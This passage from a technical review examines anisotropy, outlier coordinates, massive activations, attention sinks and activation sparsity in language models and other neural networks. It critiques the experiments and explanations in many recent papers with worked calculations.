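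The two early trends can coexist because one direction can gain a larger share of the total variance while the states around each point spread into more directions.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Li et al., 2025) used the spectrum to identify a later compression phase in OLMo and Pythia, so the decline is less likely to be a quirk of nearest-neighbour estimates. During this phase, variance persisted along the dominant directions and shrank along others, while performance on downstream tasks improved markedly. After pretraining, fine-tuning on instructions or preferences spread the spectrum out again, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards compressed it. A measurement from a base model may therefore not hold for the chatbot built from it.

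### Embedding tables are a separate case

Shravan measured the input embedding tables of six models, not their hidden states, and reported that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model. The comparison uses the length of each table's mean vector, which is 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The ranking leaves out SmolLM2-135M, whose mean vector has length 2.18. With that model included, GPT-OSS-120B's mean vector is about 10 times as long as the next longest.

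The length of a mean vector depends on the scale of the table, so multiplying every row by 60 makes the mean 60 times as long without changing any angle. The raw cosines in the same paper give a quite different ranking. For rows of roughly equal length, the length of the mean is the row length times the square root of the mean cosine. The last column gives a typical row length calculated from these two published figures.

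| Model | Length of mean vector | Mean cosine | Implied row length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | about 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | about 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

The rows of GPT-OSS-120B's embedding table appear to be very long and to lean only slightly toward a common direction. Normalisation removes that length before the vector reaches the first block. SmolLM2 has by far the narrowest cone of the six models. All six tables, including Qwen3-32B's, have cosines far below those of the Qwen3 hidden states, so a network's hidden states can form a narrow cone even when its embedding table doesn't.

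### Speech, images and a model without attention

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured mean cosines in models of speech and images as well as text. Every layer of the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Most image transformers were clearly anisotropic in some layers, but ViT had low cosines throughout and MiT was close to isotropic. Of five networks they classed as convolutional, only ResNet-50 was anisotropic.

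Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, confirmed the result for XLSR-53, a multilingual speech model. They sampled 1,000 pairs of vectors, each covering about 20 milliseconds of Spanish speech, and reported an anisotropy of 0.46. Their printed formula uses one minus the cosine, which would make the mean cosine 0.54, but they interpret values near 1 as strong anisotropy, which fits a mean cosine of 0.46. Both values are far higher than isotropy would produce, since cosines between isotropic vectors with 1,024 coordinates are typically within a few hundredths of zero.

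The vectors were still useful despite the lean, because small differences between similar vectors distinguished the words. Rosina Fernandez and colleagues searched 1,000 recordings for a spoken word by comparing vectors directly, with no further training. At the best layer, 55 per cent of the top ten results contained the word, compared with 17 per cent for standard acoustic features.

Mamba, a language model without attention, is a useful check on whether the narrow cone is specific to transformers. It keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory. At each token, it shrinks the old contents slightly and adds a projection of the new input. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, extracted these raw states from a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and found a mean cosine of 0.9999 between sentences, an angle of less than one degree. For RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size,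 the mean cosine was 0.9985 using the sentence-summary token and 0.984 using the average over each sentence's tokens.

The model's token outputs, however, are closer to a transformer's hidden states than the raw state is. The raw state is a memory inside a block, and the model applies a learned projection and a gate before passing anything on. Averaged over each sentence, the token outputs had a mean cosine of 0.9966 on a standard set of sentence pairs but only 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences, and Wagh and Singh don't explain the gap.

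Averaging token vectors also makes a cone look narrower. If single tokens have a mean cosine of c and vary independently, averages over n tokens have a mean cosine of about c / (c + (1 − c)/n). For c = 0.5 and n = 20, this gives 0.95. The figures for sentence averages in RoBERTa and Mamba are therefore not comparable with those for single tokens in Llama or Pythia.

ELMo and Mamba show that a network can become strongly anisotropic without self-attention. Wagh and Singh suggest that Mamba's slow decay and shared input projection push every state in the same direction, but they did not test this. Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, so the result can't separate the effect of its architecture from that of its training loss.

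### Whether attention makes the cone inevitable

Godey and colleagues conclude that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, answer with a counterexample: the large models in the Pythia family, which they describe as isotropic. Godey and colleagues used the mean cosine at every layer. Machina and Mercer used both the cosine and a measure built on the partition function:

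Z(c) = Σ exp(c · w_i)

Here the w_i are the vectors under study and c is a vector of length 1. The score is the smallest value of Z divided by the largest, as c runs over the principal axes of the uncentred vectors. An isotropic cloud gives similar sums in every direction and scores near 1. If the cloud is strongly offset from the origin, Z is much larger or smaller along the mean than perpendicular to it, and the score falls. Unlike cosines, the score also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If they are very short, every exponential is close to 1, so even a narrow cone scores near 1.

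The disagreement arises mostly because the claims concern different layers. Machina and Mercer trace the isotropy of large Pythia models to the final layer normalisation, which training adjusts towards isotropy. Unlike RMSNorm, layer normalisation adds a learned vector, which can cancel an offset shared by all tokens. The output can then be centred even if the hidden states in earlier layers still share an offset. The cosine of about 0.8 in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* comes from the layers of a Pythia model excluding the last, and Razzhigaev and colleagues found that concentration grew inside Pythia-2.8B during training. On this evidence, Pythia is a counterexample only at its final output.

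Godey and colleagues' own data contain better counterexamples. MiT, which uses self-attention, was close to isotropic. So was CvT, which they count as a convolutional network but which is a transformer with convolutions added. ViT, a plain transformer, had low cosine similarities at every layer. Self-attention evidently does not force a network into a narrow cone, so "inherent" is too strong a word for what they found.

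They also tested whether a shared drift explains the cosines by correlating the mean cosine with the length of the mean hidden state across layers, and found no significant correlation in several models. This is a poor test, because the length of the mean grows with the scale of the states, and scale changes with depth. Once every state is scaled to length 1, a high mean cosine always implies a shared offset, whatever the correlation. The 2024 version also reverses the interpretation in an earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), which attributed the drift to some convolutional image models and not to image transformers.

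### Rare tokens and the softmax loss

The oldest explanation for transformers, due to Gao et al. (2019), starts from the training loss. Write w_i for token i's output vector (its row of the unembedding matrix), h for the final hidden state and p_i for the token's probability. If the correct next token is y, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes these changes:

Δw_y = η(1 − p_y)h

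Δw_i = −η p_i h, for every other token i

During training, the correct token's vector moves towards the hidden state and all the others move away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all its updates are small pushes away from hidden states. If those states share even a slight offset, the pushes add up, and rare tokens drift together in the direction opposite to that offset.

The loss pushes a hidden state h towards the correct token's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all token vectors. Once thousands of rare tokens lie on one side, a hidden state can lower all their scores by moving to the other side. The survey *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) calls this the "common enemies effect" and distinguishes it from a true narrowing, because the vectors drift in one shared direction and only look like a cone in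 a low-dimensional projection. In models that use one table for both input and output, the drift also enters the residual stream at the first step.

This account is incomplete, because plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the output vectors. The changes above sum to zero, since 1 − p_y equals the total probability of all the other tokens. For example, if the correct token has probability 0.9 and 1,000 others have 0.0001 each, the correct token's vector moves by 0.1ηh and the others' vectors move by a total of −0.1ηh.

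The usual optimisers, Adam and AdamW, break this balance. They divide each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are small. In the extreme case where every vector moves by the same amount, 1,000 vectors step away from h while one steps towards it, so the average moves away from h by almost a full step. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* credits Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) with identifying this division in AdamW as a major contributor to anisotropy in embedding tables.

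Token frequency does affect those tables. Bernas and colleagues tracked each token's vector across training checkpoints in Pythia and SmolLM2 models and found that frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position. The correlation between log-frequency and distance was about −0.5. It was weak or absent in EuroBERT, an encoder whose developers balanced its training data across languages.

Godey and colleagues tested whether rare tokens alone cause anisotropy by examining models that build words from characters or bytes. All of these models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes for both input and prediction appeared to be more so. This is evidence against rare word pieces as the sole cause. The test is imperfect because byte vocabularies also have unused entries (13 of the 256 possible bytes never occur in valid UTF-8 text). The speech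 results have a similar limit, since Whisper predicts ordinary text tokens.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* provides the best-controlled evidence. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, on the same corpus, so token frequencies were fixed. The effective rank of the output table still varied widely. Larger batches raised it, and weakening the weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) lowered it substantially. The effective rank of the last token's final hidden state hardly changed across these settings and correlated little with the table's.

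They also trained a near-copy of Pythia-14M in which the attention and MLP blocks run one after the other instead of in parallel. The effective rank of Pythia-14M's table dropped abruptly late in training, but the copy's did not. Skewed token frequencies probably push rare tokens' output vectors together, by an amount that depends on the optimiser and the training settings. This mechanism is a much less convincing explanation of hidden states, especially those in the middle of a network.

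### Sharp attention patterns

Godey and colleagues propose instead that a shared offset helps attention to focus. They took a single untrained block, initialised as in BERT, and added the same vector to every input. As they lengthened that vector, the attention weights became sharper, with higher maximums and lower minimums, although the effect was small when the vector was short. The block's outputs were also slightly more similar to one another than its inputs, even with no vector added.

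They then followed BERT models through training. In each attention head, the dot product of one token's query vector and another's key vector sets the attention score. The average query and the average key gradually came to point the same way in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Their dot products grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper over the same period. In one head they show, the opposing drift began only after 8 per cent of training.

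The algebra of softmax weakens the link between these observations. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a deviation a_i, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a deviation b_j. The score of token j for query i, before scaling, is then:

q̄·k̄ + a_i·k̄ + q̄·b_j + a_i·b_j

The first two terms are the same for every j, so softmax cancels them, and q̄·k̄ cannot sharpen attention however closely the average query and key align. The third term can sharpen it, because a large average query makes all tokens attend more to the same keys, which probably explains the result in the untrained block. This effect requires a shared offset in the queries and differences among the keys, but no shared offset in the keys.

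Even an offset in the queries need not come from the hidden states. In BERT, each query is a matrix times the hidden state plus a learned bias, and the bias could supply the whole offset. Llama and Mistral have no such bias, so any offset must come from their hidden states. On this account, their hidden states should be more anisotropic than those of Pythia, which has the bias. However, the measured cosines are 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia, although these models differ in many other respects. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show a correlation and do not prove that sharp attention needs anisotropy.

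A separate theoretical argument is that attention reduces rank because its output is a weighted average over tokens, which makes them more alike. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tests a similar claim in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B by measuring the residual stream before and after each block at the layer where the representation is most compressed. Attention raised the effective rank by an average of 5 per cent and the MLP lowered it by 7 per cent, so at that layer, at least, the compression came from the MLP. The signs were the same for both models on all three datasets. Because the paper measured effective rank, this result doesn't establish where a shared offset comes from.

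### Gradients along dominant directions

Bernas and colleagues propose that the cone forms because training reinforces directions that are already strong. They assume that, near any typical state, the data lie close to a smooth curved surface. A small displacement of size t along the surface then has a tangent part, in the flat plane touching the surface, and a normal part, which comes from the curvature and is of order t². For t = 0.1, the two parts are about 0.1 and 0.01.

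The gradient for a linear layer's weights is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so weights applied to tangent directions receive updates of order t, and weights applied to normal directions receive updates of order t². After many steps, the layer depends mostly on the tangent directions and its outputs carry mostly tangent information, which concentrates later gradients in those directions even more. Attention increases the imbalance because its scores multiply two inputs. Frequent tokens contribute most to this imbalance because their vectors vary least and so have the smallest t.

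To test this, Bernas and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the hidden states of ten models during the first 30 per cent of training, for each layer and a set of chosen tokens. They then compared the gradient energy per dimension in those directions with that in an equal number of control directions at right angles to them. In the middle layer, the ratio fell from 59 early in training to 22 late in training for OLMo-1B, and from 21 to 2.3 for EuroBERT-610m. Removing the main directions also usually made the gradients more isotropic than removing the control directions. Bernas and colleagues conclude that training creates anisotropy early and that smaller, later updates maintain it. That fits the growth and levelling-off that Razzhigaev and colleagues observed, and the weaker effect in EuroBERT fits the flatter profile of encoders.

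But the test measures gradients, and a gradient of this kind is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by a centred hidden state. Even if the error signals were random noise, unrelated to the text, the expected gradient energy in any direction would be proportional to the variance of the hidden states in that direction. A direction with 50 times the variance of another would receive 50 times the energy. We would therefore expect high ratios in any network whose hidden states are already anisotropic, whatever the cause. To support the feedback loop, a test would have to show that the gradient energy ratio exceeds the variance ratio, or that weakening the gradients along the high-variance directions early in training produces a wider cone.

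## Outlier coordinates and massive activations

In the transformers of 2021, most of the cone came from one to five coordinates, whereas explanations based on the training loss, attention or gradients treat it as a property of the whole space. Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributed to the mean cosine similarity in four models with 768 coordinates each. Three coordinates accounted for 97 per cent of it in GPT-2's last layer, two for 92 per cent in RoBERTa's last layer, and one for 88 per cent in a late layer of BERT. In word2vec, which uses fixed word vectors, no coordinate accounted for more than 3 per cent.

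The same coordinates largely determined which tokens had similar vectors, as measured by cosine similarity. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from that layer of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82 per cent after one coordinate was removed and 23 per cent after three were. A cone of this kind lies almost entirely along a few axes. We can infer from it that tokens have similar values in those coordinates, but not how their values are distributed in the other 760 or so.

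### Large at most tokens, or huge at a few

An outlier coordinate is large across most tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single extreme entry that appears in a fixed coordinate at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an entry as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of the about 40,000 entries that a short prompt produces at a given layer are massive. They lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. The largest is about 2,000, while the median is 0.2.

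Sun, Chen and colleagues also looked for outlier coordinates, meaning coordinates that, in nearly all texts, exceed 6 in at least a quarter of layers and at 6 per cent of tokens. They found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them held a massive activation. The two also occur separately in image models. CLIP has massive activations at a few image patches, whereas MAE has no massive activations but has one coordinate that is large at every patch.

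A coordinate can be both an outlier coordinate and the site of a massive activation, as coordinate 334 in Gemma 2 2B is. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) reports its values averaged over layers. They are about 2,044 at the marker that opens the text, 326 at the first word, and between 115 and 150 at many ordinary words. The average magnitude over all coordinates is about 1.2.

### How a massive activation forms

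Massive activations usually appear within a single layer. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in layer 2 of 32, stay almost constant until layer 30, and then shrink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports a sudden onset in all ten models it examined, for example at layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 4B, the onset layer was the same for different kinds of prompts and for prompt lengths from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens.

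The results for Llama 3 are less consistent. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that massive activations first appear at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) traces them to the MLP of layer 2 in Llama 3.2 3B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented them in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP's output. The activations may build up over more than one layer in this family.

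Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how one MLP block can produce such large numbers. The MLP in Llama and Qwen models multiplies two projections of its input:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the normalised hidden state, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive. In Llama 2 7B, the tokens that acquire massive activations fall in this near-linear range. Each output entry is then a sum of products of two linear functions of x, so it grows with the square of the input. In the affected coordinates, a single direction s dominates this sum. Since x has length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, the output in coordinate k is approximately

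λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k d cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and s and λ_k is a constant set by the weights. With 4,096 coordinates, d cos²θ averages 1 for a random direction but is 1,024 for a state 60 degrees from s. A moderately aligned token therefore gets an output about a thousand times as large as a typical token's. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s and differ mainly in λ_k, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

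The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and in the early layers these maps turn it towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in first position and found that over 98 per cent acquired massive activations in each of seven models. Full stops and newlines align with s for a similar reason, as many early attention heads at those tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

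RMSNorm contributes to the massive activation through its learned factors. In layer 7 of Qwen3 4B, the first token's state is concentrated in coordinates with large factors, so the MLP receives a larger input for it than for other tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that removing that normalisation step made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. When the MLP was removed instead, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded with depth. The MLP thus seems to sustain the massive activation while RMSNorm affects its size, although the second result also means that this MLP is not the only possible source.

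Once a massive activation appears in the residual stream, it stays nearly constant through the middle layers, because they add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected coordinates. One or more late blocks then add a similar amount with the opposite sign, which largely cancels it.

### The link to attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its relevance. Massive activations make it easy for the model to create one. At the first token of Llama 2 7B, the two massive entries average 2,557 and −1,507. Before its learned scale factors are applied, RMSNorm reduces them to about 55 and −32, and reduces an entry of 0.2 to 0.004. The next attention block therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the first token is. That token's key is also nearly constant, and many heads learn queries that match it.

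Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head assigns its full weight even when no token holds useful information. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens in Llama 2 7B add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position, much as a bias term would. They then trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head to serve as an explicit bias. This model developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard model.

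The attention maps for Qwen3 4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* already show a sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the MLP that produces the massive activation. This is evidence against the paper's view that sinks are a consequence of massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide stronger evidence against it. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

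| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Each block's output also normalised | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Entry-by-entry tanh function instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gates that depend on the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
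| Loss computed only beyond the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sinks can exist without massive activations (third row), and massive activations can grow tenfold while sinks become rare (last row). Massive activations also don't require an MLP that multiplies two projections. The largest activation was still 688 with purely linear MLPs and 637 with attention blocks in place of the MLPs, although in both cases the values built up over several layers.

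*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that attention sinks cause massive activations, rather than the reverse. During training, a sink concentrates gradients on the first token. The gradient that passes back through RMSNorm is inversely proportional to the length of the hidden state, so a longer state passes back a smaller gradient. On this account, massive activations develop because they limit the first token's gradients. The paper also describes a change to the model that largely suppresses massive activations but retains the sinks, which fits this explanation.

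### Why particular coordinates

These mechanisms explain why values are large in some direction, but not why they are concentrated in single coordinates. If rotating the residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, no axis should be special. When the axes are special in practice, researchers say the space has a privileged basis.

RMSNorm is one reason for this, because it learns a separate factor for each coordinate. Another is the Adam optimiser, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) identifies as the most likely cause. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent steps along that line whichever axes we use. Adam rescales each entry separately, so its first step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam's first step is along the gradient itself. The training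 path therefore depends on the axes, and structure can build up along them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that AdamW's settings affect the size of massive activations. The largest activation ranged from 1,855 to 3,818 as they changed how long the optimiser averages past gradients, and reached 12,275 without weight decay. All these runs used AdamW, so they can't show whether an optimiser that doesn't favour particular axes would produce no massive activations.

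Token frequency is also related to outlier coordinates. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues studied two outlier coordinates in BERT, 308 and 381. A token's frequency in the training data correlated much more strongly with the size of its entries in these coordinates than in random ones. When they disabled both, BERT predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom.

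This does not establish that frequency causes outliers, despite the paper's title. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or a speech model, and suggested that their vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens were too small to produce them. But they found two in an image transformer, whose inputs are patches of pixels and have no word frequencies. Frequency explains massive activations at the first token even less well, since almost any vocabulary item develops them in that position.

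### Removing single coordinates

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, tested whether models need their outlier coordinates. They looked for coordinates where both learned parameters of the layer normalisation, the scaling factor and the added constant, were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. In BERT-base these were coordinates 308 and 381. Setting their parameters to zero in all 12 layers changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. This raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same to random pairs of coordinates gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, removing two outlier coordinates raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

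Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell 28 points, from 84% to about 56%. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning BERT on each task, it lost at most 2.9 points on any task. The model could evidently learn to do the tasks with its other coordinates.

Some dominant coordinates mattered less. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers of their models and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered output distributions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. This could happen if the unembedding matrix gives such a coordinate nearly the same weight for every token, since softmax would then cancel its effect.

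Roh and colleagues ran a larger removal experiment on current models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They set one coordinate to zero at every token and every layer after the embedding, measured accuracy on 50 questions per subject, and repeated this for every coordinate. They then ranked the coordinates for each subject by how much accuracy fell.

| Coordinate removed | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
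|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 56.5% |
| Most damaging in each subject | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| 2nd | 38.7% | 46.8% |
| 10th | 69.0% | 52.4% |
| 100th | 72.0% | 54.3% |

Removing the coordinate that mattered most reduced Qwen's accuracy on four-choice questions to the level of random guessing. Most coordinates hardly mattered. In an average subject, only about 12 of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates lowered accuracy by 4 points or more when removed.

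Some of the drop is due to selection, because the ranks and the scores come from the same 50 questions, each worth 2 points. If we test thousands of coordinates, removing a few will lower the score by chance, which could easily explain the small drop at rank 100. But the large drops are real. Roh and colleagues also ranked coordinates by their average size on a different 50 questions, and removing the largest then lowered Gemma's score by 11.4 points and Qwen's by 37.6. Removing the second largest lowered Qwen's score by 49.9 points, but removing the fifth largest lowered it by only 0.2.

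### Artefact, bias or information

Roh and colleagues conclude that these coordinates store information about the subject of a text. Some of their evidence is persuasive, and it shows that individual coordinates can have a recognisable meaning. Gemma's coordinate 2106 is largest at words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in a question about respiration, and at "fatty" and "acids" in one about lipids. Coordinate 1068 is largest at function words such as "the" and "to".

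The case is weaker for coordinate 334, which ranks first by size in both biology and mathematics. Its value is 147 at "biology" and 138 at "Krebs", but also 121 at one instance of "the" and 116 at a question mark. The topic adds perhaps 30 to a large constant. Setting the coordinate to zero removes both the constant and the variation, along with the value of 2,044 at the opening marker. Replacing the coordinate with its average value would remove only the variation, but Roh and colleagues do not report that test.

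Their check for subject-specific effects also leaves out the top-ranked coordinate. At rank 5, removing a coordinate chosen for the subject being tested lowered the score by 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for a coordinate chosen for another subject. This suggests that the lower-ranked coordinates are somewhat specialised by subject, but the largest losses may have a more general cause.

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the replacement test on massive activations by changing the values once, at the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally. Setting the values to zero made Llama 2 7B's perplexity infinite and reduced its average accuracy on five tasks from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their averages over 100 texts raised perplexity by at most 0.02 and left accuracy at 69 per cent. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being present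 but hardly on how they vary, so they act like a bias term.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports an experiment on Qwen3 4B that supports the same conclusion. The experiment removed entries only from the first token's state, before attention, in the layers after the massive activation appears. Removing the largest entries reduced accuracy on a set of science questions from 87 to 29 per cent, while removing the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm factors raised it slightly, to 88 per cent. The first token can't attend to anything after it, so its state contains no information about the question. A model can therefore lose most of its accuracy without losing any stored knowledge of the subject, and part of the collapse in Qwen3 8B may have the same cause.

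The evidence best supports the interpretation that massive activations act as biases. They are also artefacts in the sense that a different design avoids them without increasing perplexity, but a model trained with them needs them to function. Outlier coordinates that vary from token to token probably combine a constant with some information about the text.

### Why zeroing is not like noise

Setting an entry of size x to zero moves the hidden state by a distance of x. At the first token of Llama 2 7B, zeroing both massive activations moves the hidden state by about 2,970. Isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate, a tenth of the median entry, moves it by only about 1.3. To move it as far as the zeroing does, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 46 per coordinate.

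Zero also never occurs in that position. The larger massive activation has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so zero is 18 standard deviations from its mean. Zeroing the massive activations also makes the other coordinates larger after normalisation, because the massive values no longer contribute to the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by. If the remaining entries have a root mean square of 0.5, they reach the next block about 90 times as large as before.

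The replacement test is closer than removal to what noise does. Setting the larger entry to its average typically shifts it by about 141, hundreds of times the median entry, yet the output hardly changes. Llama 2 7B thus depends heavily on the value of this coordinate at the first token but is barely sensitive to moderate changes in it. Removal experiments measure only the dependence, so they don't show whether small isotropic noise does harm. However, noise scaled to the length of the state, or rounding scaled to its largest entry, grows with the massive activation.

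## Sparse neurons, sparse features and error correction

A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise, so small noise doesn't change the output when the input is well below zero. For example, if noise raises the input from −0.5 to −0.4, the output is still zero. This protection requires most units to be inactive for any given token, but it doesn't require hidden states to use few directions. MLP neurons are often sparse in this way. The residual stream mostly isn't sparse in its own coordinates, though it may be in a much larger set of feature directions.

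### Where transformers are sparse

An MLP's neurons are the entries of the vector between its input and output matrices. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counted the nonzero neurons in transformers that use ReLU. In T5-Base, a text model with 3,072 neurons per layer, about 3 per cent were nonzero after training, compared with 50 per cent at random initialisation. Layer averages ranged from 1.1 to 12 per cent. Different tokens activated different neurons. In the first layer, 93.5 per cent of neurons were active less than a tenth of the time, but every neuron was active for some tokens.

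Sparsity also emerged when Li and colleagues trained image models on random labels or random pixels, so it doesn't depend on structure in the data. They trace it to the start of training, when the output weights are random and an active neuron adds a random vector to the output. With a squared-error loss, a neuron with activation p and output weights v at that point adds ½p²‖v‖² to the expected loss whatever the target is, so gradient descent reduces p. The proof covers only the first step, but in T5 the share of active neurons fell early in training and stayed low.

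Activations in current models are rarely exactly zero. *Prox* (2026) identifies SwiGLU, the gated MLP in Llama 3 and Qwen3, as the most widely used gated form. SwiGLU uses the SiLU function, which returns zero only when its input is zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that switching a model from SiLU to ReLU for fine-tuning made about 80 per cent of activations zero but left the model uncompetitive. When training also switched randomly between activation functions, the model was competitive and still very sparse.

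For smooth functions, researchers can instead measure how many entries a model can do without. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest entries of a chosen vector to zero in every layer and measured accuracy on nine tasks. The table gives the largest share of zeros at which pretrained models kept at least 99 per cent of their original accuracy.

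| Model | MLP neurons | MLP input coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 51% |

The last column, for the normalised hidden state, is weak evidence of sparsity. In a Gaussian vector, which is dense, the smaller half of the entries hold only 7 per cent of the squared length, so a model could probably lose them with little harm to its performance. The hidden state is best described as dense apart from its few outlier coordinates and massive activations. The neuron figures for the largest models are harder to explain by comparison with a Gaussian vector, because the smallest 74 per cent of such a vector's entries hold 26 per cent of its squared length.

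Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, and their activations had a lower effective rank relative to their width. But effective rank was a poor predictor of which vectors tolerated zeros. The gate values, SiLU(W_gate x), had about the same relative effective rank as the neurons but tolerated far fewer zeros.

Researchers look for sparsity in feature directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In a 2024 Apollo Research progress report, Stefan Heimersheim estimates that roughly 100 of 20,000 features, or 0.5 per cent, are active in GPT-2 small. The model's hidden state has 768 coordinates.

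These numbers partly reflect the method, since training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. Some features are also known to be dense, such as those for a token's position in the text.

### Superposition and interference

A model with 768 coordinates cannot give 20,000 features directions that are all at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, it uses directions that are nearly at right angles instead. If feature k has strength f_k and direction φ_k, a vector of length 1, the hidden state is h = Σ f_k φ_k. A later layer can read feature j by taking a dot product:

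φ_j · h = f_j + Σ f_k (φ_j · φ_k), summed over every k other than j

The sum on the right is interference, the unwanted reading that other active features leave on feature j.

Suppose a two-dimensional space holds three features, with directions 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU recovers the feature strengths exactly. If two are active, their readings are 0.5 each, half their true strength. If all three are active, their vectors cancel and the hidden state is zero.

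Superposition therefore depends on sparse features. If features have random directions in d coordinates and s of them are active with strength 1, the interference on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about √(s/d). In 4,096 coordinates, this is 0.1 when 41 features are active and 1 when 4,096 are active.

### Why computing in superposition calls for error correction

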